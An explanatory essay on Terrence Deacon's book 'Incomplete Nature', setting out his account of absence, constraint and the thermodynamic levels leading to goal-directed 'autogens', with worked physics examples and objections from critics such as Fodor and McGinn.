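# Terrence Deacon's "Incomplete Nature": absence, constraint and the origin of goals

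## Absence and constraint: what the book tries to explain

*Incomplete Nature: How Mind Emerged from Matter* is a book of some 600 pages by Terrence Deacon, an American anthropologist and neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley. W. W. Norton published it in November 2011. Deacon's earlier book, *The Symbolic Species* (1997), dealt with the evolution of language. In this one he starts before life existed and tries to explain how purpose, function and meaning could arise from matter that has none of them. He proposes a theory of three levels of dynamics, of which only the third has goals of its own. According to the physicist Robert Logan's *Review and Précis of Terrence Deacon’s Incomplete Nature* (2012), Deacon wants to clarify the principles that a history of how life on Earth began would have to respect, not to provide that history.

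A heart beats in order to circulate blood. Someone walks to the letterbox hoping for a letter. The word "Paris" on a page means a city that may be thousands of kilometres away. The natural explanation in each case involves something that is not there: circulation that the next beat has yet to produce, a letter that perhaps nobody wrote, or a distant city. In physics, what happens next depends on what is present now. An unwritten letter cannot exert a force on anyone, yet the person still walks to the letterbox.

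*Deacon’s Incomplete Nature (con’t.)* (2012), a post on Matthew Segall's philosophy blog Footnotes2Plato, describes several familiar answers that Deacon rejects. One is the homunculus, the "little man" inside the machine, an explanation that looks mechanical but attributes purpose to a smaller component with the same unexplained powers. Deacon considers intelligent design worse, because its designer is a black box that nobody may ever open. He also rejects Alfred North Whitehead's philosophy, in which some form of experience exists throughout nature from the start. Deacon wants to explain how purpose arose where there was none.

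### Ententional and absential

Deacon coined two words for what the heart, the walk and the word have in common. *Ententional* describes all things that are incomplete in themselves through "being in relationship to, constituted by, or organized to achieve something non-intrinsic" (quoted in Logan). *Absential* describes the feature that makes them ententional, which is that their existence is "determined with respect to an essential absence" (p. 3, quoted in Footnotes2Plato).

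Deacon deliberately made *ententional* resemble *intentional*. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the aboutness of mental states, such as a belief or a fear being about something. Deacon's term includes this but is much broader. His examples include functions, which something can satisfy or fail to satisfy; adaptations, which correspond to features of an environment; thoughts, which have contents; and values, which matter to a self. A bacterium's enzyme is ententional because it has a function, though the bacterium has no thoughts about it.

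"Absential" means more than "non-existent". The absence has to be a specific one, and the thing would be something else without its relation to that absence. The absence of elephants from a human heart doesn't count, because it has no bearing on what a heart is.

Deacon's image for an effective absence is the hole at the hub of a wheel. The hole holds an axle and limits how the wheel can move, which shows that an absence can have consequences. But running water can wear a hole of the same shape through a rock, and that hole isn't for anything. The hub's hole has a function only because a wheelwright had a use for it.

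Deacon also draws an analogy with zero, which transformed mathematics, and hopes that science will gain in a similar way from taking absence seriously. In the numeral 205, the middle digit is a mark on the page that signifies there are no tens. The mark is ententional because it refers to something, but the missing tens themselves have no effect. The analogy is a good argument for having a notation for absences, but it doesn't show that absences cause anything.

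A heart fits the definition better. Even when it is healthy and pumping, the sign of absence is that it would keep its function if it failed. A fibrillating heart moves almost no blood, but moving blood is still what it is for, which is why doctors call the condition a malfunction, whereas a rock with a hole in it cannot malfunction. The wish for a letter is the purest case, because the letter may never exist, and in that case nobody can explain the walk by saying that a future event caused it.

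### Entropy, constraint and work

Deacon looks for his answer in thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, and the argument depends on a few of its ideas.

If ten gas molecules are flying about in a box, the chance of finding all ten in the left half at a given moment is one in 1,024. With a hundred molecules it is about one in 10³⁰, and a real box holds vastly more. The lopsided arrangement is possible, but there are overwhelmingly more ways for the molecules to be spread out than bunched up. Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer can measure, such as volume and temperature. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, and in practice it rises until it can rise no further. At that point, called equilibrium, the molecules keep moving, but changes in opposite directions are equally likely,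 so the gas as a whole stays the same.

Deacon dislikes the description of entropy as disorder, which textbooks often use, because "order" tends to mean whatever pattern somebody recognises. He proposes constraint instead, which he defines as "the property of being restricted or being less variable than possible". Pruett (2025) explains the advantage in *Uncovering the Face of Nature*, a dissertation that closely follows the book's reasoning. If a collection of things realises only some of its possible states, its members differ from one another less than they could have, and one can say so without comparing them to an ideal shape. In a whirlpool, for example, water molecules move in fewer ways than they could, whether or not anybody sees a spiral. On this reading, an increase in entropy is a decrease in constraint.

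The definition is only as objective as the list of possible states it relies on. For a gas, that list comes from physics, but it is much less clear where it comes from for a heart or a train of thought. Without a list, "less variable than possible" is vague.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, use "constraint" for any reduction in the degrees of freedom of a physical process, that is, in the number of independent ways it can vary. A constraint therefore need not be a barrier. One of their examples is the whirlpool in a draining bath, where streams of water hinder or reinforce one another and no wall forces them into a circle. Another is the narrow range in which the heart and lungs keep the ratio of oxygen to carbon dioxide in the blood.

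A calculation helps show what this has to do with causes. It compares two ways of doubling the volume of one mole of an ideal gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) that starts at 300 kelvin, roughly the temperature of a warm room.

In the first, a thin partition holds the gas in one half of a rigid vessel, with a vacuum in the other half. Removing the partition lets the gas fill the vessel. The gas does no work, because it pushes nothing along, and its temperature ends up the same as before.

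In the second, the gas sits in a cylinder behind a piston that carries a load, and the surroundings keep everything at 300 kelvin. Lighten the load very gradually, so that the piston creeps outward until the volume has doubled. Molecules that strike a retreating piston bounce off a little slower than they arrived, and the energy they lose goes into moving the load, while heat from the surroundings makes up the difference. The work comes to

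nRT ln 2 = 1 × 8.314 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 1,730 joules,

where n is the number of moles, R the gas constant and T the temperature. That is about 1.7 kilojoules, enough to raise a 70-kilogram person two and a half metres.

The gas has the same initial state and the same final state in both expansions. Its energy is the same at the end as at the beginning, and its entropy rises by 5.8 joules per kelvin. Only the arrangement around the gas differs. Two constraints are involved. The first is the confinement of the gas to half the space, which both expansions use up. The second is the cylinder with its movable piston, which remains intact and makes the difference between 1.7 kilojoules of lifting and none. To lift a load, the gas must have only one way to expand, with the load in its path. Rigid walls alone are not enough, since the first vessel had those too.

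Where do cylinders come from? Somebody has to cast and bore them, and that is work, which takes moulds and lathes, which are constraints again. García-Valdecasas and Deacon take this point from the biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues, who observed in 2008 that work requires constraints on the release of energy, and that constraints in turn take work to make. For an engine the chain leads outside, to a factory. An organism closes it. A cell spends energy building the membranes and enzymes through which it will channel its next supply of energy. (Kauffman's formula needs a qualification, since García-Valdecasas and Deacon also say that a whirlpool's constraint arises spontaneously, without work against any opposing tendency. It holds for cylinders and membranes better than for whirlpools.)

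The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi anticipated this view in "Life's Irreducible Structure" (*Science*, 1968). He argued that two principles govern a machine: the laws of physics and chemistry, and the boundary conditions that harness those laws. When a machine breaks or an animal dies, the boundary conditions change but the laws do not. In living things, he thought, DNA supplies those conditions. The philosopher Alicia Juarrero also anticipated Deacon in *Dynamics in Action* (1999), which analyzes intentional action in terms of constraints in complex dynamical systems. Unlike her, Deacon denies that the existing theory of such systems can account for life, let alone mind.

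### The argument and its critics

Put into steps, Deacon's case runs like this:

1. Functions, purposes and meanings make a physical difference to what happens.
2. What makes the difference is no additional substance or force.
3. A constraint is a real absence of possibilities, and it channels work.
4. So something absent can matter causally, and no cause has to reach back from the future.

People who hope for letters walk to letterboxes more than people who don't. This shows that a hopeful brain differs physically from an indifferent one, and that the difference moves their legs. It doesn't show that the difference moves them *because it is about a letter*, so it leaves open whether purposes themselves make a physical difference, even though that seems obvious. In *Incomplete Cognition*, R. Scott Bakker presents the book's problem from the standpoint of eliminativism, the view that goals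 and meanings as we ordinarily conceive them don't exist. He writes that we credit them with causing things, but find "only absence and perplexity" when we try to explain them. An eliminativist can take that perplexity as a fact about our explanations rather than about nature.

A less drastic alternative in biology is the "selected effects" theory, developed by the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander. On this theory, a heart is for pumping because pumping by earlier hearts helped their owners leave descendants. Every cause in this account lies in the past and was present when it acted. García-Valdecasas and Deacon object that natural selection works like a sieve and leaves out the physical work by which an organism keeps itself going. That complaint is fair, but they are less fair in calling the theory's functions an observer's projection, since for Millikan and Neander a function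 is a matter of historical fact. García-Valdecasas and Deacon openly assume, rather than argue, that ends are causally real, and set out to show how this could come about.

Hardly any biologists would now dispute the second step, because vitalism, the belief in a special life force, has few defenders left. But Segall, writing as a follower of Whitehead, rightly objects that matter without any trace of experience is also an assumption. Deacon answers that even if everything has experience, Whiteheadians must still explain, as he must, why living things are so unlike stones.

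The argument depends most on its third step. When the piston rises, is the cause an absence or the steel? Philosophers have long argued over whether absences cause anything, and their stock example is a houseplant that dies because a neighbour who promised to water it did not. The plant would have lived if she had watered it, but it would also have lived if the mayor had, and nobody says that the mayor killed it. Anyone who counts absences as causes must either accept a vast number of them or use a norm, here the promise, to pick out the relevant one. Others hold that the plant died of what happened in its drying cells, and that "nobody watered it" is a useful explanation but does not name a cause. Adrian Johnston's essay *Lacking Causes*, in *Speculations VI* (2015), places Deacon in a tradition of thought about "privative causality" that runs from Locke and Kant to the psychoanalyst Jacques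 Lacan.

Using a norm to pick out absences would be awkward for Deacon, because norms are among the things he wants to derive. Constraint avoids this problem, since the volume that the cylinder closes to the gas is a physical quantity and doesn't need a norm, such as a promise, to make it relevant. But the steel is still there, and its atoms turn back every molecule that hits them. Deacon grants this. He writes in the book that constraints do no work but are "the scaffolding upon which the capacity to do work depends". García-Valdecasas and Deacon add that a constraint has effects only when some particular physical thing embodies it, so what is present does all the pushing.

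The absence is still useful in explanation. A brass or glass cylinder with the same bore would yield the same 1.7 kilojoules, so an explanation based on the excluded volume covers all three cylinders, while one based on steel atoms covers only the steel one. García-Valdecasas and Deacon give a biological parallel. Vertebrate blood carries oxygen with an iron-based molecule, haemoglobin, while many invertebrates carry it with a copper-based one, haemocyanin. This is a good reason to explain things by their constraints, but it does not add a second cause alongside the wall.

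The philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor made a version of this point in *What are trees about?*, his review for the London Review of Books in May 2012. He wrote that an army can overrun a country though no single soldier can, but the army just is the soldiers taken together, and it would be a kind of miracle if its powers came from anywhere else. The gas example doesn't refute him, because "taken together" includes how the parts are arranged, and the cylinder is parts arranged in a certain way. Fodor also suspected that if neurons are the real causes, an emergent mind would have nothing to do. Deacon can reply that the constraint is how the neurons are organised, with no separate agent above them, but then the absence seems much less mysterious than it did at the start of the book.

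The philosopher Colin McGinn attacked the idea of causation by absence in *Can Anything Emerge from Nothing?*, published in the *New York Review of Books* in June 2012. Deacon replied in a letter to the editors that McGinn had focused on a "nontechnical, mostly heuristic" use of the word "absence" in the first chapters and ignored most of the rest of the book. This defence is only partly convincing, because near the end of the book, in a passage that Logan quotes, Deacon still says that constraints are "neither material nor dynamical" and that they are "something missing".

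Even if we accept all of this, and agree that absences matter in the modest sense that constraints explain what work gets done, the conclusion does not cover the walk to the letterbox. The cylinder wall *prevents* the missing paths, which the molecules would otherwise have taken through it, whereas the person walks down the garden path *for the sake of* a missing letter. Deacon calls both the paths and the letter "absences", which makes the two cases look more alike than they are.

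García-Valdecasas and Deacon try to close this gap by treating the goal itself as a constraint. A recipe limits the cook's actions enough to produce something recognisable as a cake, without settling where every crumb will go. A driver crossing town takes whichever streets are clear, as long as they lead to the destination. Goals are general in this way, and so are constraints, which exclude a range of outcomes and leave the rest open. Likewise, in an acorn, the DNA sequence restricts which proteins form, the proteins restrict how the cells interact, and so on up to the shape of a leaf. The comparison with a recipe is helpful, but a recipe already represents a cake to somebody who can read it. García-Valdecasas and Deacon admit a similar limit in their account of the acorn, which so far only describes what needs explaining.

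Fodor's best objection is that constraint alone doesn't explain aboutness. A tree's rings form a very regular pattern that indicates the tree's age, but they aren't *about* its age, whereas "George Washington slept here" is about Washington. Constraint accounts for the regularity in the rings, but something further has to account for the aboutness of the sentence. Fodor suggested that thoughts get their aboutness from their causal relations to the things they concern, and he thought Deacon should have pursued this idea. He also doubted that absence was the common thread. A function may concern something not yet achieved, but when Fodor asked what consciousness would be the absence of, he answered, "Search me." He admitted to skipping much of the book, which counts against his verdict on its details but hardly against that question.

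McGinn had a related worry about experience. In his letter, Deacon complained that the review confused self-organising processes, such as whirlpools, with the end-directed processes that he thinks are characteristic of life. McGinn replied that the distinction did not help, because if having ends were enough for sentience, liver cells and amoebas would be conscious. Deacon claimed in the letter only that his model gives "hints about mental experience", and McGinn took this as a retreat from the book.

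Functions are more promising to explain than feelings or sentences about Washington, and Polanyi's comparison suggests why. A cracked cylinder harms the engine's owner, who had a use for the work, but not the gas or the steel. When a cell's membrane fails, the cell itself stops existing, along with the process that had been rebuilding the membrane.

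## Homeodynamics and morphodynamics: why self-organisation is not yet purpose

Whirlpools, snow crystals and hurricanes take on a regular form without anyone shaping them. Scientists call this self-organisation. Cells also build their own structure, so some theorists have suggested that life is a complicated case of self-organisation. Deacon thinks life depends on self-organisation, but that self-organisation alone has no goals. His argument begins with the direction things change in when nothing interferes.

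### Spontaneous and forced change

Deacon calls change *orthograde* when it runs in the direction a system takes spontaneously, and *contragrade* when something forces the system the other way. *Can Computers Create Meanings?* (Hayles, 2019) illustrates the difference with a reservoir. The water presses on the dam and, if the dam gives way, spreads over the land below, which is an orthograde change. Pumping the water back up would be contragrade.

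Every contragrade change depends on an orthograde one. In the cylinder of the previous section, the gas tends to expand and the load tends to fall. The piston between them prevents both from happening at once, so if the gas pushes harder, the load rises. This is work in Deacon's sense, in which one spontaneous change causes another that would not have happened spontaneously. The rise is contragrade only for the load. The gas, load and surroundings together still change in the direction the second law requires.

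Deacon's less familiar claim is that this kind of opposition can produce a new direction of spontaneous change. If two orthograde processes keep working against each other, and something outside the system sustains both, the system may settle into a pattern and return to it after a disturbance. The pattern is orthograde for the driven system but contragrade for its parts, which would lose it if left alone.

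Deacon distinguishes levels of dynamics by what happens to constraints at each. In *homeodynamics*, constraints dissipate spontaneously, as when heat evens out. Deacon and Koutroufinis (2014), in *Complexity and Dynamical Depth*, place a gas approaching equilibrium at this level, along with a pendulum slowed by friction and a wound-up clock. The clock belongs there despite its intricacy because it only uses up the energy in its spring. It would generate new constraints only if its own movement rearranged its gears.

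*Morphodynamics* is Deacon's name for self-organisation, a process that spontaneously amplifies constraints into regular form while something outside drives it. According to the website The Information Philosopher, his examples include basalt columns and the polygons that form in some soils.

Hayles quotes the book's summary of the levels (p. 324), in which thermodynamic change tends spontaneously toward "constraint dissipation", morphodynamic change toward "constraint amplification", and teleodynamic change toward "constraint preservation and correlation". Deacon locates goals at the teleodynamic level.

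### A fluid heated from below

Convection is the standard example of morphodynamics. In a shallow layer of oil between two horizontal metal plates, with the lower plate warmer, there are two orthograde processes. One is conduction, which carries heat upward as faster molecules jostle slower ones. The other is buoyancy. The warm oil at the bottom is less dense than the cool oil on top, so it tends to rise while the cool oil sinks. Conduction works against buoyancy, because a warm blob that starts to rise loses heat to the cooler oil around it and so loses its lift. Viscosity, the friction within the fluid, also slows the blob.

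The Rayleigh number compares what drives the flow with what resists it:

Ra = gαΔTd³ / (νκ)

In the numerator, g is the acceleration due to gravity, α is the fraction by which the fluid expands per degree, ΔT is the temperature difference between the plates, and d is the depth of the layer. In the denominator, ν is the kinematic viscosity and κ is the thermal diffusivity, which measures how fast temperature differences even out. The ratio has no units, and its critical value is about 1,708 for a layer between rigid plates that conduct heat well.

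For a silicone oil about fifty times as viscous as water, α is roughly 0.001 per degree, ν is 5 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second and κ is 10⁻⁷ square metres per second. A layer five millimetres deep then has a Rayleigh number of about 245 for each degree of temperature difference, so convection begins at about seven degrees. The Rayleigh number increases with the cube of the depth, so a layer twice as deep needs a difference of less than one degree.

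Below the critical value, any stirring dies away and conduction carries all the heat. Above it, a slight upward drift somewhere in the layer grows, because more warm oil follows, and cool oil comes down beside it. The layer divides into parallel rolls, each about as wide as the layer is deep, with neighbouring rolls turning in opposite directions. The molecules still jostle in all directions, but their average motion now follows the rolls. A drift too small to notice has become a restriction on how the whole layer moves, which is what Deacon means by amplifying a constraint. (The hexagonal cells that Deacon and Koutroufinis describe are typical of thin layers with an open top, like those that Henri Bénard studied around 1900. There, differences in surface tension do much of the work.)

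Nobody designs the rolls; physical conditions determine their form. The depth of the layer sets their width, the properties of the oil set the threshold, and side walls or chance disturbances decide which way a given roll turns. If someone disrupts the rolls with a rod, they form again as long as the heating continues. When the heating stops, viscosity brings the oil to rest, the temperature evens out within minutes, and no trace of the pattern remains.

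Deacon and Koutroufinis hold that there are no intermediate stages between the levels, and compare the steps to first-order phase transitions, such as the freezing of water. Convection doesn't fit the comparison well. Its threshold is sharp, but in an ideal layer the flow's speed grows continuously from zero just above the threshold instead of jumping.

### Three reasons for denying it goals

Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, give three reasons why self-organisation is not enough for life or for purpose.

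The first argument against treating self-organisation as purposeful is that it undermines itself. A convecting fluid depends on a temperature difference between bottom and top, and by carrying heat upward it reduces that difference unless something outside renews it. Taken alone, this would count against living things too, since yeast in a sealed jar of sugar solution uses up the sugar and dies. The relevant difference must be whether anything in the system holds back the consumption. When food runs short, some bacteria build a tough spore and shut down nearly all their chemistry, but convection rolls have no such response.

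Their second reason is that the form belongs to no "self". It results from the gradient and the material, and "self-organisation" means only that nobody imposed the form from outside. This seems right for the oil, because the same oil in the same apparatus gives the same kind of rolls regardless of which rolls formed before. By contrast, a pea and a bean planted in the same soil grow into different plants because of something in each seed.

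Finally, they argue that such a pattern cannot replicate. A convection cell can only disturb the fluid next to it, which then forms a cell according to local conditions. But replication is a poor test for goals, because a sterile mule still seeks food. Their explanation of why the cell cannot replicate is more useful. Nothing inside a convection cell embodies its form, so nothing could rebuild that form in new material, whereas a mule replaces many of its body cells every day.

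### Terminal and target-directed processes

Falling stones, dissolving sugar and thawing food all end up in a definite state, so a process can have an end state without having a purpose. Deacon and García-Valdecasas call these processes *terminal*. They run spontaneously until some variable reaches a maximum or minimum and can change no further in that direction. No work drives them to that state, and they cannot succeed or fail. The biologist Ernst Mayr had a similar category, "teleomatic", which Deacon's glossary illustrates with a falling rock.

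*Target-directed* processes do work to reach or keep a state short of that limit, and conditions inside the system determine where they stop. Putting on a coat, for example, slows the loss of body heat. Stirring tea also qualifies because it takes work and changes how fast the sugar dissolves, even though the sugar would have dissolved anyway.

However, work against a spontaneous tendency cannot be sufficient for purpose. A thunderstorm can lift hailstones for kilometres against gravity, but nobody would call their height a goal of the storm. García-Valdecasas and Deacon also require that the target state have value for something that benefits from it. They define benefit in terms of survival to avoid assuming the values they want to explain. On their account, a system benefits when its work preserves the arrangement that makes it do that work.

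Even a whirlpool in a draining bath, which seems to fail this test because it ends when the water does, prolongs its own existence a little. The swirl and its core of air leave less of the drain open, so the bath empties more slowly than it would without them. Engineers use the same effect in vortex valves that limit the flow through storm drains. The whirlpool still has no goal in Deacon's sense, because nothing in it adjusts the flow when the water runs low. In their 2014 paper *The transition from constraint to regulation at the origin of life*, Deacon, Srivastava and Bacigalupi describe this missing feature as regulation, meaning changing a system's constraints when conditions would otherwise carry it away from its target.

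Snow crystals are a harder case for the argument. Once formed, they need no continuing flow of energy and last as long as the air stays cold and moist enough, so they do not undermine themselves as convection does. Crystals can even pass on their form. Sodium chlorate forms left-handed and right-handed crystals, and fragments knocked off a crystal in solution can seed others of the same hand. García-Valdecasas and Deacon reply to a similar objection that one part of a crystal represents another only for an outside observer. Even if so, the first crystal causes the second's handedness whether or not anyone is observing. Their point that crystals do no work to counter a disruption is more convincing. A snow crystal is stable because it has settled near an equilibrium, and it melts if the air warms.

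García-Valdecasas and Deacon, responding to a reviewer of their 2024 paper who asked whether hurricanes might have a target, answered that a hurricane dissipates the energy gradients that started it, does no work to oppose the increase of entropy, and so ends itself. But a hurricane draws its energy from warm seawater, and its winds increase the evaporation that sustains it. Many hurricanes end because they reach land or cooler water, not because they have used up their supply. Organisms don't oppose the increase of entropy overall either, because they can keep their own entropy low only by adding more to their surroundings. A better answer is that hurricanes do nothing to secure their energy supply when it is at risk. The surrounding winds largely determine a hurricane's course, and it does not turn back at the edge of the warm water, whereas a bacterium swimming towards a higher concentration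 of sugar does change course.

Not everyone draws the line between self-organisation and purpose where Deacon does. The philosophers Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich explain biological purpose by the way an organism's activity helps maintain the conditions for its own existence. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (García-Valdecasas, 2021) reports that they are prepared, somewhat reluctantly, to consider that some non-living self-organising systems might have purposes too. A hurricane, for example, can increase the evaporation that fuels it, which makes this reasonable.

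The Old Faithful geyser in Yellowstone erupts on a fairly regular schedule. Water collects underground and heats up under pressure until it boils and bursts out, and then the chamber refills. Deacon and colleagues grant that this keeps temperature and pressure within a range, much as feedback does in a thermostat. But they consider it "regulation" only by analogy, since the regularity does nothing to preserve the structures that produce it. However, the hot water deposits silica, which lines the channels and helps them hold pressure, so the geyser does help to build its own plumbing. The same deposits can also block a vent, and nothing slows them when they start to do so. The geyser differs from an organism because it lacks any process to correct this, not because it contributes nothing to its own structure, as the 2014 paper claims.

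### Does the argument need maximum entropy production?

The second law of thermodynamics does not specify how fast entropy increases. The maximum entropy production principle adds that a system driven away from equilibrium settles into the state that produces entropy at the highest rate its constraints allow. Deacon and Koutroufinis treat this as an essential property of self-organising systems, and García-Valdecasas explicitly bases his 2021 argument on it. If whirlpools, candle flames and convection cells form because they are the fastest way to use up what sustains them, their organisation hastens their own destruction, and a living thing must somehow reverse that tendency.

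The principle is much less secure than the second law. The physicist Roderick Dewar proposed a general derivation in 2003, and in 2007 Geoffrey Grinstein and Ralph Linsker published a critique disputing that it held far from equilibrium, which is where self-organisation occurs. Convection itself shows why a general rule is difficult. When heat flows at a rate Q from a plate at temperature T₁ to a cooler one at T₂, it produces entropy at the rate

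Q × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁).

Self-organisation such as convection can raise or lower the rate of entropy production, depending on which external conditions are fixed. Suppose that conduction alone would carry 100 watts from a lower plate at 310 kelvin to an upper plate at 300 kelvin, producing entropy at about 0.011 watts per kelvin, and that convection doubles the heat carried for a given temperature difference. If both plates are held at those temperatures, the flow rises to 200 watts and entropy production doubles. If the heater instead supplies a fixed 100 watts and the upper plate stays at 300 kelvin, the lower plate cools to 305 kelvin and entropy production falls by about half.

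The example also shows that running down a gradient is different from maximising entropy production, though the two tend to be conflated in the argument. With fixed temperatures, convection produces more entropy but does not reduce the gradient. With a fixed supply of heat, it halves the gradient while producing less entropy. Evidence for either effect is therefore not evidence for the other.

Deacon and colleagues call the maximum entropy production (MEP) principle debatable and say that self-organisation cannot fully account for living things "irrespective of the validity of the MEP principle". They are right about that limited conclusion. Because of how convection works, convection rolls vanish when the heating stops, however fast they were producing entropy, and nothing in them would slow the loss or restore their form without renewed heating.

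García-Valdecasas's stronger version is harder to defend. If self-organising systems do not always maximise entropy production, purpose cannot in general consist in reversing a tendency to do so. The limited conclusion also does not show that a system must preserve itself to have goals. The example of convection cannot settle that question, because the answer depends on Deacon's account of what a goal is.

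According to the 2014 paper, processes that limit themselves hint at what is missing. The protein shell of a virus assembles from loose molecules, much as a crystal grows, but it stops growing when it closes, even if more molecules surround it. A closed shell can keep its contents together without a continuing supply of energy, but if it breaks, it cannot by itself make the proteins for a new one.

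## Teleodynamics: the simplest system with a goal of its own

A poliovirus carries a strand of RNA inside its protein shell, or capsid, and depends on an infected cell to reproduce both. Deacon imagines replacing the RNA with a few molecules that can make more of themselves and the material of the shell. The result would be simpler than a virus and wouldn't need a host. He calls it an *autogen*, or autogenic virus ("autocell" in his early papers). It is his model of *teleodynamics*, in which linked morphodynamic processes preserve the constraints that keep them all possible.

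### How the autogen works

The autogen combines two processes that are common in living cells. One is *reciprocal catalysis*. A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up. Here, each catalyst speeds up a reaction that produces the next, and the last speeds up the reaction that produces the first. The other process is *self-assembly*, in which molecules spontaneously fit together, as they do in forming crystals and capsids.

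In the scheme that García-Valdecasas and Deacon gave in 2024, the surroundings supply two raw materials, a and d:

- Catalyst f turns a into catalyst c and a by-product, n.
- Catalyst c turns d into catalyst f and a by-product, g.
- Molecules of g assemble into a closed shell, which tends to enclose some c and f.

Suppose each f produces four molecules of c an hour, and each c produces one of f. Both catalysts then grow exponentially at a rate of √(4 × 1) = 2 per hour, doubling every 21 minutes. Left alone, the reaction ends when a or d runs out, or when catalysts drift away or break down faster than new ones form. Self-assembly also ends if left alone. It removes g from the solution until molecules leave the growing shell as fast as they join it, or until the shell closes.

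The by-product g links the two processes. It is most concentrated where catalysis is fastest, so shells tend to form there and trap catalysts. A closed shell keeps a and d out, so catalysis stops before it uses them up. If heat or a collision later breaks the shell where a and d are plentiful, catalysis resumes, produces more g and builds a new shell. When the contents scatter, two or more shells may form in place of one, which is a simple kind of reproduction. A foreign molecule that happens to work in the cycle can pass to later shells, so a limited form of evolution is possible too.

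The cycle fails if the shell breaks where a or d is lacking, or if the catalysts scatter too widely for g to build up. It can also fail if a foreign molecule replaces a component and spoils a reaction.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon say that catalysis requires the catalysts to stay close together, but in their scheme c and f never have to come into contact, because each needs only its raw material. With a and d available everywhere, a single molecule of c could produce f, which would produce more c, even if they drifted far apart. Closeness matters mainly for the shell, because g assembles only when it is concentrated.

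### Could anyone build one?

Deacon and García-Valdecasas call the autogen "a potentially realizable entity" and consider their claims about it testable. So far the evidence comes from a simulation and experiments on its separate parts.

Leijnen, Heskes and Deacon, in *Exploring Constraint*, describe a simulation called the Autogenic Automaton. Particles move about a grid of 10 by 10 squares, each with a one-in-ten chance per step of moving to a neighbouring square. Six kinds of particle take part in catalysis, and a seventh builds crystals that can hold catalysts. The researchers measured constraint by how unevenly the particles were spread:

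Ĥ = −(1 / log₂ 100) Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of particles on square i. An even spread over all 100 squares scores 1, an even spread over ten of them scores 0.5, and a single pile scores 0. In runs with self-assembly alone, 1,000 particles bunched together most when their tendency to detach was intermediate. Crystals fell apart if particles detached too easily, but if particles hardly detached at all, many small crystals used up the loose ones and none could grow large. Coupling self-assembly to catalysis produced a further constraint that resisted dissipation and carried over to new particles.

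The simulation shows that the logic of the autogen is consistent. Leijnen and colleagues say they did not aim for physical accuracy, and they chose how readily particles move and attach. In a real solution, those rates would determine whether a shell could close in time.

Chemists have produced the two halves of the autogen, reciprocal catalysis and a shell, separately. In 2009 Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce reported a pair of RNA enzymes, each of which joined two pieces of RNA to make the other. Given a supply of pieces, their numbers doubled about once an hour. *Evolution of a virus-like architecture and packaging mechanism* (2021) describes using laboratory evolution to turn a bacterial enzyme into a capsid of 240 subunits that packages the RNA encoding it. That capsid still depends on a cell to read the RNA and make the protein. An autogen would have to produce its shell material as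 a by-product of reciprocal catalysis, and Deacon and his co-authors have not reported an experiment that does this.

Timing may be the main obstacle. As an illustration, take a shell 30 nanometres wide, about the size of a poliovirus, and a catalyst the size of a small protein, with a diffusion coefficient D of about 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second in water. The time it typically needs to drift one shell's width, L, is

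L² / 6D = (3 × 10⁻⁸)² / (6 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ seconds.

Capsids take far longer to assemble. In 2019, Rees Garmann, Aaron Goldfain and Vinothan Manoharan published measurements showing that single capsids of the virus MS2 took seconds to minutes to form around RNA. In ten seconds the catalyst would typically drift nearly 80 micrometres, or about 2,600 shell widths. An autogen that burst in open water would therefore lose its catalysts long before a new shell could close around them.

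Several things could offset this. The shell might crack without bursting, the catalysts might stick to it, or pores in a rock might hold everything together. A larger patch of reacting solution would also help, because the time it takes to disperse grows with the square of the distance. A patch one millimetre across would take about half an hour to spread out, long enough for shells to form inside it. But those shells would enclose whichever catalysts were nearby, rather than the contents of any particular broken shell. It would be misleading to call this an individual repairing itself, because it would be a population producing new members.

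### From persistence to a goal

García-Valdecasas and Deacon identify the autogen with what they call its *hologenic constraint*, the mutual dependence of its two processes, each of which supplies conditions the other needs. The catalysts restrict which reactions happen quickly and the shell restricts where molecules can go, but the hologenic constraint is not a further restriction on molecules. It can persist while new molecules replace the old ones. They hold that it persists even when the shell is broken and its contents are dispersed, provided the parts can still reassemble.

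They claim that the autogen has normativity, meaning that its own persistence is a target it can reach or fall short of. They also attribute memory to it, because the same organisation returns after damage, and discrimination, because it behaves differently when broken and when intact.

The argument that such a system has a goal starts from the fact that it can lose its organisation. Damage sets off chemical work, which the organisation channels into restoring itself, so it persists partly because of its own effects. García-Valdecasas and Deacon infer that it can benefit from those effects and be harmed by their absence. If so, the restored state has value for the autogen itself, whether or not anyone is watching, and the work is done for the sake of that state.

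If the chemistry works, it supports the argument up to the claim that the organisation helps to cause its own continuation. Showing that this continuation benefits the system is harder. Fresh aluminium reacts with air almost at once, forming an oxide that seals the surface and stops the reaction. If a scratch exposes more metal, it reacts and the seal forms again. The oxide even protects the metal needed for the next repair, yet nobody thinks that any of this is good for the aluminium. Deacon could answer that the oxide does not make more aluminium, whereas an autogen makes all its own parts and can multiply. The repair does work differently, but it isn't clear why that difference should make it a benefit.

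García-Valdecasas considers the related charge that the theory assumes benefit when it should derive it. He replies that self-repair and self-regulation are physical dispositions, and he defines the self as the physical state that maintains them. His definition lets one say which changes preserve an autogen without asking what an observer wants. But it doesn't show that being preserved is good for the autogen, unless "good for" means only "tends to preserve".

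This thinner meaning still lets us say that a shell molecule that fails to bind has malfunctioned, while a grain of sand nearby has not. But it doesn't justify saying that persistence matters to the autogen the way food matters to a hungry animal. Deacon and García-Valdecasas themselves say that the model lacks "any semblance of subjectivity".

A closed autogen is also an odd candidate for a goal because it does nothing. The reactions that lead to it run spontaneously and then stop, much like the terminal processes that Deacon says have no goals. Deacon and colleagues describe the closed state as a "set point", comparable to a thermostat's temperature setting. In favour of treating it as a goal, the shell closes while a and d remain outside, so it preserves a capacity to react that catalysis alone would have exhausted. Seeds are also nearly inert, yet it makes sense to say that a seed's coat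 protects the embryo.

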